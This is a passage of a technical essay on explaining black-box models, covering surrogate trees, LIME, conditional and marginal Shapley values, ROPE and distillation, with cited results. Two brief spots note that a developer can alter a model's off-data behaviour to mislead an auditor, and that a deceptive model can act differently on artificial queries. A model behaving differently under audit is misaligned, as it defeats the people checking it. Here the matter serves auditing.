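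A complex generator can even get the marginals wrong. *Hierarchical Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2026) measures the total variation distance between the real and artificial distributions of each categorical feature, then averages over the features. The results below are in percentage points, for the Adult data on incomes and the German data on loan applicants. TVAE is a generator based on an autoencoder:

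| Generator | Adult | German |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Random forest | 7.0 | 10.8 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 12.9 | 12.3 |
| CTGAN | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| TVAE | 10.1 | 38.8 |

Independent sampling does best on this measure because it copies the marginals, and the measure does not reflect the dependence it loses. The four learned generators may capture some of that dependence, but they add errors that independent sampling does not make. TVAE did much worse on the German data, which have only 1,000 records, but small samples cannot fully explain the errors because all four generators also distorted the much larger Adult data. On some problems, these errors could outweigh the benefit of preserving dependence, and a tree extracted with a learned generator would then be less faithful to the black box on real cases than one extracted with independent sampling.

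## The same fault in explanations of single predictions

An extracted tree describes a black box as a whole, but a rejected loan applicant usually wants to know what led to that one decision. Two popular ways to find out, LIME and Shapley values, also run the black box on artificial inputs. In their basic forms, both create these inputs without accounting for how the features depend on each other, so they can go wrong in the same way as an extracted tree.

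### LIME on tabular data

LIME fits a small surrogate around the case that needs explaining. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, describe how it works on tabular data:

1. Draw artificial cases, taking each feature from a normal distribution with that feature's mean and standard deviation in the data.
2. Run the black box on each query and record the probability it returns.
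3. Weight each query by its closeness to the case. If n features are all on a standard scale, a query at distance d gets a weight of exp(−d²/σ²), where the default width σ is 0.75√n.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted queries by ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. The coefficients are the explanation.

Another version of LIME first divides each feature into ranges and draws values within a range, but it too treats the features separately.

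The weights in step 3 don't remove impossible queries, because they depend only on how far a query is from the case, not on whether it could occur. Suppose that age and experience each have a standard deviation of 12 years, and LIME is explaining a decision about a 24-year-old with 2 years' experience. A 24-year-old with 14 years' experience is one standard deviation away and gets a weight of 0.41. A 36-year-old with 14 years' experience differs in both features, so the distance is 1.41 and the weight is 0.17, which means the impossible worker counts 2.4 times as much as the plausible one.

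For normal features, weighting shrinks LIME's round cloud of queries to a variance of σ²/(σ² + 2) in every direction. With two features correlated at 0.9 and a case at the centre of the data, queries outside the ellipse that holds 95% of real cases carry about 20% of the total weight, compared with 46% before weighting. The default kernel width σ grows with the number of features. With ten features, queries outside the same pair's ellipse carry about 38% of the weight, so weighting barely helps.

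The weighted queries are also centred in the wrong place. LIME draws queries around the average case, and the weights move the centre only 2/(σ² + 2) of the way towards the case being explained, which is 64% with two features and 26% with ten.

Laugel and colleagues found a similar problem. They trained a random forest on two interlocking half-moons of points and used LIME to explain three predictions in different parts of the data. The forest's boundary ran in different directions near the three points, but LIME's linear boundaries had similar slopes and followed the overall shape of the data.

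A narrower kernel makes the explanation more local, but it gives most queries almost no weight. Laugel and colleagues tried a width of 0.5 on the half-moons dataset. For a case at the mean of two normally distributed features, that width gives an effective sample size of 21% of the queries. With ten features it gives 0.04%, so LIME's default 5,000 queries would be equivalent to about two equally weighted ones.

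They proposed drawing the queries somewhere else. Their method searches outwards from the case until it finds the nearest point that the black box classifies differently, then samples evenly in a small ball around that point. To compare the methods, they measured each surrogate's agreement with the black box in a small ball around each test case:

| Data set | LIME | LIME with a narrower kernel | Sampling at the nearest boundary |
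|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

These gains come from sampling in the right area, not from more realistic queries. Sampling evenly from a ball ignores the dependence between features, and the search can reach a boundary in a part of the input space that contains no data. The test points are also drawn evenly from a ball, so the scores measure fidelity on inputs some of which may be impossible.

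Making the queries realistic requires changing step 1. Saito and colleagues did this with a generative neural network in the tests described earlier.

Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, varied the realism of the samples more gradually. They explained a random forest's predictions at 50 points of another half-moon data set, starting with samples spread evenly over a small square around each point, then reshaping them in stages to look more like the real data. As the samples became more realistic, the surrogates moved closer to those fitted to real data from the same square. But reshaping each feature separately, as the usual version of this transformation does, restored only the marginals and not the dependence between features.

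### Hidden patches and deleted words

For images, LIME first divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels. Each query hides a random set of patches by blacking them out or filling each with its average colour. The surrogate is a linear model with one yes/no feature per patch, and a large coefficient marks a patch that the prediction seems to depend on. *Explaining the Unexplained* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes an older method that slides a single grey box across the image and records how the prediction changes.

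Hiding patches produces images unlike any photograph. If a picture has 50 patches and LIME hides each with probability one half, more than 99% of the queries have over 15 patches missing. A classifier trained on photographs may lose confidence because a hidden patch contained the lighthouse or because the picture now contains flat shapes with sharp edges, and the surrogate cannot separate the two effects.

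LIME creates text queries by deleting words, which causes the same problem. Take the review "The food was not bad". Deleting "not" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, while deleting "bad" leaves the fragment "The food was not". A sentiment classifier will return a probability for both, and LIME gives them equal weight because each is one word away from the original.

Kleinlein and colleagues tried to keep image queries closer to real photographs by blurring the selected patches, adding noise to them or changing their contrast instead of hiding them. They also tried MS-SSIM as the distance for the weights. The original LIME distance compares only which patches are hidden, whereas MS-SSIM compares the structure of the original and altered images at several scales to approximate how similar they look to people.

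The black box was a vision transformer, a type of neural network, that classifies photographs. Kleinlein and colleagues used an existing collection of 25 clear images and 100 distorted copies for each of three kinds of distortion. They measured how much the explanation changed between a clear image and its distorted copy. On average, explanations changed less with MS-SSIM than with the original distance, for every distortion and every way of altering patches. With the original distance, explanations changed no more than those of standard LIME when the alteration matched the distortion (for example, blurring patches to explain a blurred image). Matching did not consistently help with MS-SSIM.

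This test measures stability rather than fidelity, so an explainer that highlighted the same patches in every image would get a perfect score. A new distance also leaves the queries unchanged, so the black box still has to classify the same strange images. Altered patches look more natural, but a blurred lighthouse may still be recognisable, and then the query does not show how much the prediction depends on it.

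### Shapley values and absent features

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among players who cooperate. In an explanation the players are the features, and the payout is the difference between the black box's prediction for one case and its average prediction. Let v(S) be the expected prediction when someone knows only the features in the set S. With M features, the share that goes to feature j is

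φⱼ = the sum of [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)],

over all sets S that do not contain j, where |S| is the number of features in S. In words, we reveal the features one at a time, record how much the expected prediction changes when j is revealed, and average over all possible orders. The shares of all the features add up exactly to the payout.

A black box needs a value for every feature, so to calculate v(S) we must fill in the absent ones. Let x* be the case, and split each input into the known part x_S and the rest. One option is to draw the rest from its own marginal distribution:

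marginal v(S) = the average of f(x*_S, x_rest), with x_rest drawn from p(x_rest).

The other draws only values that fit the known features:

conditional v(S) = the average of f(x*_S, x_rest), with x_rest drawn from p(x_rest given x*_S).

Kernel SHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values, starts from the conditional definition. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) shows that it then assumes the known and absent features are independent, which turns the conditional average into the marginal one. Kernel SHAP copies the absent features from training records, so each query combines two people's data, such as a 24-year-old's age with someone else's job, salary and 30-year career. The job, salary and career fit each other because they come from one person, but they may not fit the age.

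The loan form shows what this does to an explanation. The black box returns the applicant's shared answer when a, b and c agree, and the irrelevant feature z when they don't. Take an approved applicant for whom all four features are 1. The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, so there is 0.5 to divide:

| How absent features are filled in | Share of z | Share of each of a, b and c |
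|---|---|---|
| Each from its own column | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| All from one other applicant, as in Kernel SHAP | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Conditionally on the known features | 0 | 0.167 |

With Kernel SHAP's hybrids, an odd application number appears to matter as much as any of the three answers. Filling in each feature separately makes it look three times as important, much as it became the root of the extracted tree. Conditional sampling creates no impossible applicants, so the odd number gets no credit. Researchers disagree about whether a feature should get any credit if it influences the black box only on impossible inputs.

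*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) constructs a similar example in which the data fill only a thin part of the input space. Changing a function's values outside that part changes the Shapley explanations of real cases but leaves every real prediction the same. Developers can use this to deceive an auditor. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) fixes the problem by keeping the queries on the data.

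### Drawing from the conditional distribution

The conditional value function requires a distribution for every set of known features. Aas and colleagues proposed three ways to estimate them:

- **Gaussian.** Fit one normal distribution to all the features. A standard formula then gives the distribution of the absent features for any known values. With two features correlated at 0.9 and a known value of 1.5, the other has a mean of 1.35 and a standard deviation of 0.44. A draw of −1.5 would be more than six standard deviations away, so it almost never occurs.
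- **Gaussian copula.** Convert each feature to a normal scale by its rank, apply the Gaussian method and convert the results back. This allows skewed marginals but still assumes that the dependence has the normal form.
- **Empirical.** Take the absent values from training records that resemble the case in its known features, which requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

In a summary of the published version, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021) report that these methods were more accurate in simulations than both the independence approach and Tree SHAP, a fast method for tree ensembles that accounts for some of the dependence. In *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas*, Aas, Nagler and colleagues (2021) note that the earlier estimators still have weaknesses and replace them with vine copulas, which build up the dependence among many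 features from pairs.

Generative models can also supply the missing values. One of them, VAEAC, is an autoencoder trained to fill in any set of missing features from the others. Another, the adversarial random forest, learns to distinguish real records from artificial ones, generates better artificial records from its own leaves, and repeats this until it can no longer tell them apart. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (Blesch, Koenen and colleagues, 2025) uses this generator because it handles mixed data types with little tuning or computing power. The paper measures a feature's importance across a data set, so the generator's value for explaining single predictions is less certain.

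The analyst can also estimate the conditional average without artificial queries. This average is the prediction of the black box's output from the known features that has the lowest expected squared error. The analyst can therefore run the black box on real records and train a regression model to predict its outputs from the features in S. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, call this "separate regression" when each set S has its own model. "Surrogate regression", which takes less computation, trains one model for all the sets, with the absent features masked.

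### How accurate the conditional estimates are

Olsen and Christensen tested TabPFN, the tabular foundation model described earlier, as the regression model. It suits separate regression because it needs no retraining for each set of features. They first compared it with other estimators on simulated data, where they could calculate the true conditional Shapley values. The data had eight normally distributed features, with neighbouring features correlated at 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. They trained the black box, a smooth additive model with interactions, on 1,000 records and explained 250 predictions.

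The Gaussian and related estimators were the most accurate, but they had the advantage of assuming the distribution that generated the data. When Olsen and Christensen switched to a non-normal distribution, these estimators became notably worse. TabPFN was the most accurate regression method, and at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9 it also outperformed the generative models.

On real data nobody knows the true Shapley values, so Olsen and Christensen used an error measure from Frye and colleagues,

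MSE_v = the average of [f(x) − estimated v(S)]², over test cases and sets S.

The true conditional average minimises this error, so a lower score means a better estimate. Even a perfect estimate would not score zero, because the known features rarely determine the prediction completely. The table gives results for some of the estimators. The TabPFN row is for version 2 of the model, making one prediction per case instead of averaging the default eight:

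| Estimator | Abalone | Diabetes | Wine | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 7 | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| Average correlation | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Independence | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| VAEAC | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Random forest, separate regression | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
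| TabPFN, separate regression | 1.137 | 0.126 | 0.145 | 0.030 |

Assuming independence gave an error more than seven times that of the best estimator on the abalone data, where the features are shellfish measurements that increase together. The gap was smaller on the other datasets. The independence approach did poorly on the Adult data despite an average correlation of 0.06, possibly because that average covers only the continuous features.

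The measure favours conditional methods because it uses the conditional average as the correct answer. A high score therefore does not show that Kernel SHAP estimated the marginal value function badly.

The wine results show that a conditional estimator can also fail. The black box was a random forest, whose predictions change in steps, while TabPFN's predictions are smooth. The version of TabPFN in the table did no better than assuming independence. Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only slightly worse than the best method when it isn't the best, but on the wine data its best version had an error of 0.129, compared with 0.071 for the random forest estimator. They recommend choosing a regression model similar to the black box.

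### What conditional sampling costs

The number of feature sets doubles with every added feature. Seven features give 128 sets, and the 14 in the Adult data give 16,384. All but the empty and full sets need an estimate, so explaining the study's 162 Adult cases with 100 draws per set would take about 265 million queries. Kernel SHAP reduces this number by sampling the sets that matter most in the Shapley formula. Conditional methods can do the same, but they still need a separate distribution or regression for each set they sample.

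For the Adult cases, the independence approach took a little over an hour, TabPFN without the averaging took about 11 hours, and VAEAC took more than five days. On a version of the abalone data with eight features, TabPFN took 4 minutes, compared with roughly 12 hours for VAEAC, and its error was 3.3% lower. These times are only roughly comparable because TabPFN ran on a graphics card and the other methods ran on ordinary processors.

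Extra computing time does not make up for a shortage of records. If ten yes/no features are known, and each is evenly split and independent of the others, only one record in 1,024 matches a given case on all ten. The empirical method must then use records that match less well, which weakens the dependence between features that it is supposed to preserve. Parametric and generative methods rely instead on assumptions about the distribution, and their errors can bring back the impossible queries that conditional sampling was meant to avoid. The problem is still open in engineering, where *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves et al., 2026) lists highly correlated inputs among the conditions that standard explanation methods handle poorly.

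### The Hide&Seek experiment

Stronger correlation does not always make an explainer less accurate. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, measured how often several explainers identified one important feature as the correlation between features increased. Each case had 11 normal features, and the probability of a positive outcome was 1/(1 + e^U). The formula for U depended on the sign of feature X₁₁. In one of three problems, for example,

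U = X₁X₂ if X₁₁ is negative, and U = X₃² + X₄² + X₅² + X₆² − 4 otherwise.

X₁₁ therefore matters in every case, because it determines which of the other features count. Ellinson and colleagues gave every pair of features the same correlation, from 0 to 0.9, and recorded the share of cases in which each explainer listed X₁₁ as important. These are averages over the three problems:

| Correlation | LIME | SHAP | L2X | REAL-x | Hide&Seek |
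|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9% | 81.3% | 57.7% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 0.3 | 28.5% | 81.5% | 54.7% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 33.9% | 82.0% | 57.1% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 67.5% | 90.1% | 55.4% | 96.7% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 87.5% | 96.7% | 55.5% | 99.3% | 99.4% |

L2X, REAL-x and Hide&Seek are neural networks that learn to select the important features for each case. LIME and SHAP rank all the features, and Ellinson and colleagues counted the top five. Five features chosen at random would include X₁₁ 45% of the time, so LIME did worse than chance with independent features and much better than chance at a correlation of 0.9.

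A likely reason is that correlation changes the problem as well as the queries. With independent features, U in the example above averages zero whether X₁₁ is positive or negative, so X₁₁ has no consistent effect for a linear surrogate to find. At a correlation of 0.9, the product X₁X₂ averages 0.9 while the other formula still averages zero, so X₁₁ by itself helps predict the outcome. The black box may then respond to X₁₁ in a way LIME can detect even with independent queries.

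The experiment does not isolate the effect of unrealistic queries. It scores each explainer against the formula that generated the data, not against what the black box learned. It also uses LIME to explain a neural network but SHAP, in its Tree SHAP form, to explain an ensemble of trees, so their scores are not directly comparable. Each figure comes from a single run per problem.

Hide&Seek itself uses marginal sampling. One of its two networks gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the real value is blended with a random value from the same column. The second network predicts the outcome from the blended record. Training rewards accurate predictions and low weights, so only features needed for accurate prediction keep high weights. Blending can create impossible records, but the second network trains on them, with real outcomes as labels, so it does not have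 to extrapolate as a fixed black box would.

Ellinson and colleagues also tried replacing the random values with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that preserve their dependence on each other. On five of the six original problems, which had independent features, the results were almost the same, but on the sixth the share of important features found fell from 98% to 89%. Marginal sampling also did better on the correlated data. The guarantee behind knockoffs fails when the choice of features to replace depends on the case, as it does here, so this is not a clean test of conditional sampling.

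Hide&Seek did worse on real, correlated features. Ellinson and colleagues applied the same formulas to credit-card records, using bills and payments from consecutive months as features and age in place of X₁₁. On the three problems with a switch, the share of selected features that were irrelevant rose from 3–4% with independent normal features to 28–39%. Stronger correlation is one possible cause, but bills and payments also have very different distributions from the simulated features.

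## When off-distribution queries are wanted

Some questions about a black box concern inputs that do not occur in the data. A lender may want to know whether its model ever approves an applicant who reports no income. Anyone can type an impossible combination of answers into an online form, and the model will return a decision. Queries that imitate real applicants reveal little about such cases, so the analyst has to query inputs unlike those in the data.

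### Describing the whole function

Craven accepts uniform sampling for a tree that should match the network equally well everywhere. But whether coverage is even depends on the scale used for each feature. If income runs from 1,000 to 10 million, only 1% of draws spread evenly over income fall below 100,000. If the draws are spread evenly over the logarithm of income, half of them do.

Uniform queries can also miss a fault that affects few inputs. If a model breaks a rule on one input in a million, 10,000 uniform queries have about a 1% chance of including such an input. Someone who needs certainty must check every input or use a verification program, like the one that found the fault in the Pong tree.

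### Two features that are always equal

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a small example in which staying on the data hides what a model uses. Two yes/no features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal, and each is 1 half the time. The black box returns x₁ and ignores x₂:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁.

For a case in which both features are 1, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, so there is 0.5 to divide. The Shapley values depend on the expected prediction when only some of the features are known:

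| Known features | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The share of x₂ is the average of what it adds when revealed first and when revealed second:

conditional share = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

marginal share = ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.

The conditional method therefore splits the credit equally, while the marginal method gives all of it to x₁.

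As with the repeated answers on the loan form, fitting a surrogate only to real cases cannot show which of the two features the black box uses. A tree with one split on either feature matches every real decision, and both splits have a gain of 0.5. A single query with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 shows that the black box uses x₁, because it returns 1. When queries draw x₁ and x₂ independently, the gain from x₁ stays at 0.5 and the gain from x₂ falls to zero.

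*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the system equally well. One remedy it suggests is to permit fewer kinds of explanation, for instance only the simplest. That would not help here, since the two trees are equally simple.

The difference can have serious consequences. If x₁ is an applicant's district and x₂ is their ethnicity, in a completely segregated town, a tree that splits on ethnicity would wrongly suggest that the lender's model takes ethnicity as an input. Splitting on district would describe the model correctly, although its decisions would still divide applicants exactly by ethnicity.

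### The argument for marginal values

Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal values are correct in principle, and not just a convenient approximation. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers someone enters into the program. A person's age limits their experience in the world, but typing a different age into the model leaves the experience field as it was. To find the effect of an input, we should therefore set it to a value and leave the other inputs alone. In the notation of causal inference, with S for the set of known features,

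E[output | do(x_S = x*_S)] = marginal v(S).

Many papers therefore call the marginal value function "interventional". On this view, Kernel SHAP computes the right quantity, and the more realistic replacement values proposed by Aas and colleagues make the result worse.

The causal argument does not justify sampling every input independently. Setting some inputs breaks their dependence on the rest, but the remaining inputs still depend on each other. Kernel SHAP preserves this dependence by copying all the absent features from one record, whereas an instance model made of separate marginals removes it.

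Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear functions, taking the true contribution of feature j to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Marginal Shapley values came closer to this than conditional ones on both simulated normal data and smartphone measurements. But for a linear function, that contribution is the marginal Shapley value by definition, so the experiments could hardly have favoured the conditional method. A linear function also behaves predictably outside the data distribution, so the main objection to marginal sampling does not apply.

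Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar conclusion in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019), starting from a list of properties an explanation should have. One property, Dummy, requires that a feature get no credit if changing it never changes the model's output. Conditional values violate it. In one example, a model returns y² and ignores x. One very rare record has x = 5 and y = 5. In all the others, x is 1 and y is 1 or 2. The prediction for the rare record is 25, compared with an average of about 2.5. Since either feature identifies the record, the conditional method divides the difference equally between them and gives x 11.25.

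Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing on real data. A linear model of disease progression in 442 diabetes patients used only three of ten features, but the other seven also had nonzero conditional Shapley values. The estimation method may be partly responsible. They averaged the model's predictions over training records that matched the case, and a patient with an unusual measurement may have no match but themselves. If all of a patient's values are unique, all ten features get equal shares, whatever the model does. Averaging over near matches reduces this problem, but the results then depend on how near a match must be.

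As an alternative, Sundararajan and Najmi propose taking the absent features from one reference input, the baseline. A refused applicant could be compared with a baseline of the same age, so that age gets no credit and the explanation covers only things the applicant can change. They acknowledge that this method will probably create unrealistic inputs, such as photographs with some pixels blacked out.

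### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. Marginal values are true to the model because they credit only the features it uses, while conditional values are true to the data because they also credit features that carry the same information.

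A refused loan applicant wants to know about the lender's model. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values. They then replaced up to ten features with their averages, in order of rank, and recorded the predicted risk of default. The risk fell much further when the ranking used marginal Shapley values.

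The arithmetic guarantees this result. In a logistic regression, a feature's marginal share on the log-odds scale is exactly how much the log odds fall when that feature moves to its average, so no other ranking could do better. The test also changes each feature alone, while a real applicant who asks for a smaller loan will usually have smaller monthly payments too.

A biologist usually cares more about the mechanism that produced the data than about the model. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. If the lasso drops one of the 40 genes, the marginal method gives that gene no credit, but the conditional method can still credit it through correlated genes that the lasso kept. The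 conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking did.

The marginal method worked about as well as the conditional one when the model was an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours. For scientific discovery, a better choice of model may therefore make conditional sampling unnecessary, at least when the model is linear.

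Conditional values can also expose a proxy. Chen and colleagues predicted death within five years from health survey data, using a model that did not include body mass index. The conditional method still gave body mass index some credit because it is correlated with waist circumference and other features in the model. An auditor could look for indirect use of a protected feature in the same way, but this credit would mislead an auditor who needs to know whether the model takes the feature as an input.

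Chen and colleagues consider marginal values the better choice for most explanations because the usual goal is to explain the model itself. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly recommends marginal values for debugging and conditional values for measuring predictive importance.

### Objections to both choices

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a catch-22. Their objection to conditional values concerns redundant features. Suppose that a model multiplies two independent yes/no features, A and B, each of which is 1 half the time. For a case in which both are 1, there is 0.75 to divide. Now add a feature C that always equals B and that the model ignores:

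| Feature | Conditional, without C | Conditional, with C | Marginal, with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.375 | 0.417 | 0.375 |
| B | 0.375 | 0.167 | 0.375 |
| C | – | 0.167 | 0 |

Listing C more than halves B's share and raises A's, even though the model has not changed. If B is a protected feature and C is a harmless-looking copy, two auditors of the same model could report very different figures for B because only one listed C. The combined share of B and C is also less than B's original share, so adding the two together does not correct the explanation.

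Kumar and colleagues object to marginal values for the same reason Hooker and Mentch objected to shuffling, which is that the explanation depends on how the black box extrapolates. Their example is a model whose third feature is the product of the first two. Drawing the features separately almost always breaks this relationship.

They also doubt that either kind of Shapley value tells people how to get a better result. Take a score of 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a standard normal distribution. Someone with x = 1 gets the maximum score of 2. The average score is 0, so x gets a share of +2, and the person might wrongly conclude that a higher x would help.

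Later papers propose compromises. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) weakens the Dummy property so that a feature must get zero only if changing it affects neither the model's output nor the probability density of the input. In the example with two equal features, changing x₂ alone turns a common case into an impossible one, so x₂ no longer has to get zero. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes splitting the Shapley value into parts so that an explanation covers both the model and the dependence between features. An analyst can also report both values without a new method. Shares of 0 and 0.25 for x₂ would indicate that the model doesn't use x₂ but that x₂ carries information about the prediction.

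This dispute does not settle which queries to use when extracting a tree, because a Shapley explanation can list every feature, whereas a small tree can include only a few tests. On the loan form, a tree with the application number at its root is true to the model but a poor guide to the decisions that applicants receive.

### When the population changes

Black boxes often stay in use after the population has changed. A combination of features missing from last year's records may then become common, and a surrogate that tested the wrong one of two correlated features will start to fail. Typing errors can also produce combinations that no change in the population could, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years' experience. If the lender redesigned its form so that applicants could answer the three repeated questions differently, the application number would start to decide real cases, and the lender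 would want to know this in advance.

Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, present a method called ROPE for building surrogates that survive such changes. Ordinary fitting minimises the average disagreement with the black box on the data distribution p. ROPE considers a set Δ of small shifts δ and minimises

the average, over real cases x, of the largest disagreement at x + δ for any δ in Δ.

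Each shift mainly changes a few features by a limited amount. In effect, the method searches near every real case for the query on which the surrogate does worst. For rule-based surrogates, it tries a random sample of shifts instead of searching for the worst one.

If two features are always equal under p, a surrogate that uses the wrong one has perfect fidelity on p but fails when a shift changes only one of them. Lakkaraju and colleagues prove a more general result for numerical outputs. If the average worst-case error is at most ε, then changing any one feature by an allowed amount changes the outputs of the surrogate and the black box by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average.

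They tested ROPE on records of defendants released on bail in two states, students in two school districts and patients in two counties. In each case, they built surrogates of a neural network using one population and measured fidelity on both. MUSE is an earlier method that fits rules to the training data alone:

| Surrogate | Bail: original, new | Students: original, new | Patients: original, new |
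|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, several local models | 0.79, 0.64 | 0.68, 0.57 | 0.81, 0.69 |
| MUSE | 0.75, 0.59 | 0.66, 0.51 | 0.79, 0.61 |
| ROPE, one set of rules | 0.64, 0.61 | 0.65, 0.63 | 0.73, 0.69 |
| ROPE, several sets of rules | 0.82, 0.77 | 0.73, 0.71 | 0.84, 0.78 |

The single set of rules lost little fidelity in the new population, partly because its fidelity was lower to begin with. On the bail data it was 11 points worse than MUSE in the original state and only 2 points better in the new one. The version with several sets, which divides the data into groups and fits rules to each, did best in every column, so a surrogate with enough capacity could be robust without losing fidelity in the original population.

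Another test suggests that the shifted queries helped to identify which features the black box uses. Lakkaraju and colleagues used a logistic regression as the black box so that they could compare its coefficients with those of each surrogate. The distance between the two sets of coefficients was 2.69 for a single ROPE model, compared with 4.28 for SHAP and 4.37 for LIME.

These results support querying a short distance from real cases rather than anywhere in the input space. The new populations consisted of real people, who presumably had few impossible combinations of features. If the analyst knows which new population to expect, unlabelled records from it are better queries than artificially shifted records.

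### Copying with unfamiliar inputs

Copying a model does not always require realistic queries. A linear function of ten features has 11 unknown numbers, its ten coefficients and a constant. Any 11 queries determine these numbers if no query's output could be calculated from the outputs of the others, even if all 11 describe impossible people. Queries taken from real cases could do worse, because if two features are always equal in those cases, the outputs determine only the sum of their coefficients.

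Neural networks are harder to copy. In knowledge distillation, a small network, the student, learns to imitate a larger one, the teacher. *Knowledge distillation* (2021) treats this as matching two functions, so the student and the teacher receive exactly the same altered version of each image. The teacher's answer is then the correct target however strange the image looks. The researchers could therefore alter the images aggressively and train for much longer than usual. A standard ResNet-50 network eventually matched the test accuracy of a much larger teacher on every data set they tried. This shows that students can learn from unusual inputs, but it doesn't show that any input would work, because the altered images still came from relevant photographs.

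A student can also come to agree more with its teacher on kinds of input that were not used in distillation. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) distilled networks on ordinary photographs and tested them on modified ones. For one teacher-student pair, some distillation methods raised agreement on images reduced to their edges from 12% to at least 30%, though at 30% the student still disagreed with the teacher on most of these images.

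A student's accuracy is weak evidence that it has copied its teacher. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) compared ordinary distillation with a random control on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. For one teacher, the control gave the best accuracy. The paper concludes that distillation may often help by discouraging overfitting rather than by passing on knowledge. It also found that students copied more of the teacher's behaviour when the teacher made more errors on its training data. This would be useful for extraction, because an explanation should reproduce the black box's mistakes.

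Poor queries can still prevent a network from learning, as Liu and colleagues' experiment with a barely trained GAN showed.

### Why a small tree is different

If some permitted surrogate matches the black box on every input, it has perfect fidelity under every distribution, and the choice of queries affects only how easily the learning algorithm finds it. If no permitted surrogate matches on every input, the best one depends on the distribution, because reducing errors on some inputs usually increases them on others.

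A student with enough spare capacity can learn what a teacher does on off-distribution inputs and still learn what it does on ordinary ones. A large network comes closer to this than a decision tree does. For example, a network with one hidden layer of 20 simple units can exactly represent a function that returns 1 when an odd number of 20 yes/no features are "yes". A tree that tests one feature at a time needs 2²⁰ − 1 splits, or about a million, to represent the same function.

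A readable tree cannot match the black box on both real and off-distribution inputs. On the loan form, a tree that starts with the application number needs seven splits to match the black box everywhere. If the form repeated its question ten times instead of three, such a tree would need 21 splits, although one split on any of the answers would still match the black box for real applicants. Success in distillation is therefore weak evidence about which queries suit a small tree.

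### Choosing a query distribution

Different purposes call for different queries:

| Purpose | Suitable queries |
|---|---|
| Explain decisions about the present population | Real cases, or generated ones that preserve the dependence between features |
| Find out which inputs the model responds to | Real cases with one or a few features changed, even if the result is impossible |
| Learn which features carry information about the outcome | Real cases or conditional draws |
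| Prepare for a known new population | Unlabelled records from that population |
| Prepare for small, unknown changes | Real cases with the small changes that cause the most disagreement |
| Copy the model for every possible input | Queries spread over the whole input space, with a surrogate large enough to match the model |
| Audit a developer who may be hiding something | Realistic queries, since a deceptive model can behave differently on artificial ones |

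An analyst with two purposes can fit a separate tree for each. On the loan form, the analyst would fit the first tree only to applicants whose three answers agree, to show how the lender decides today. One split on any of those answers would match every decision. The second tree would use only queries in which the answers disagree, to show what would happen if applicants began to give inconsistent answers. One split on the application number would match those decisions. Each tree would have its own fidelity score.
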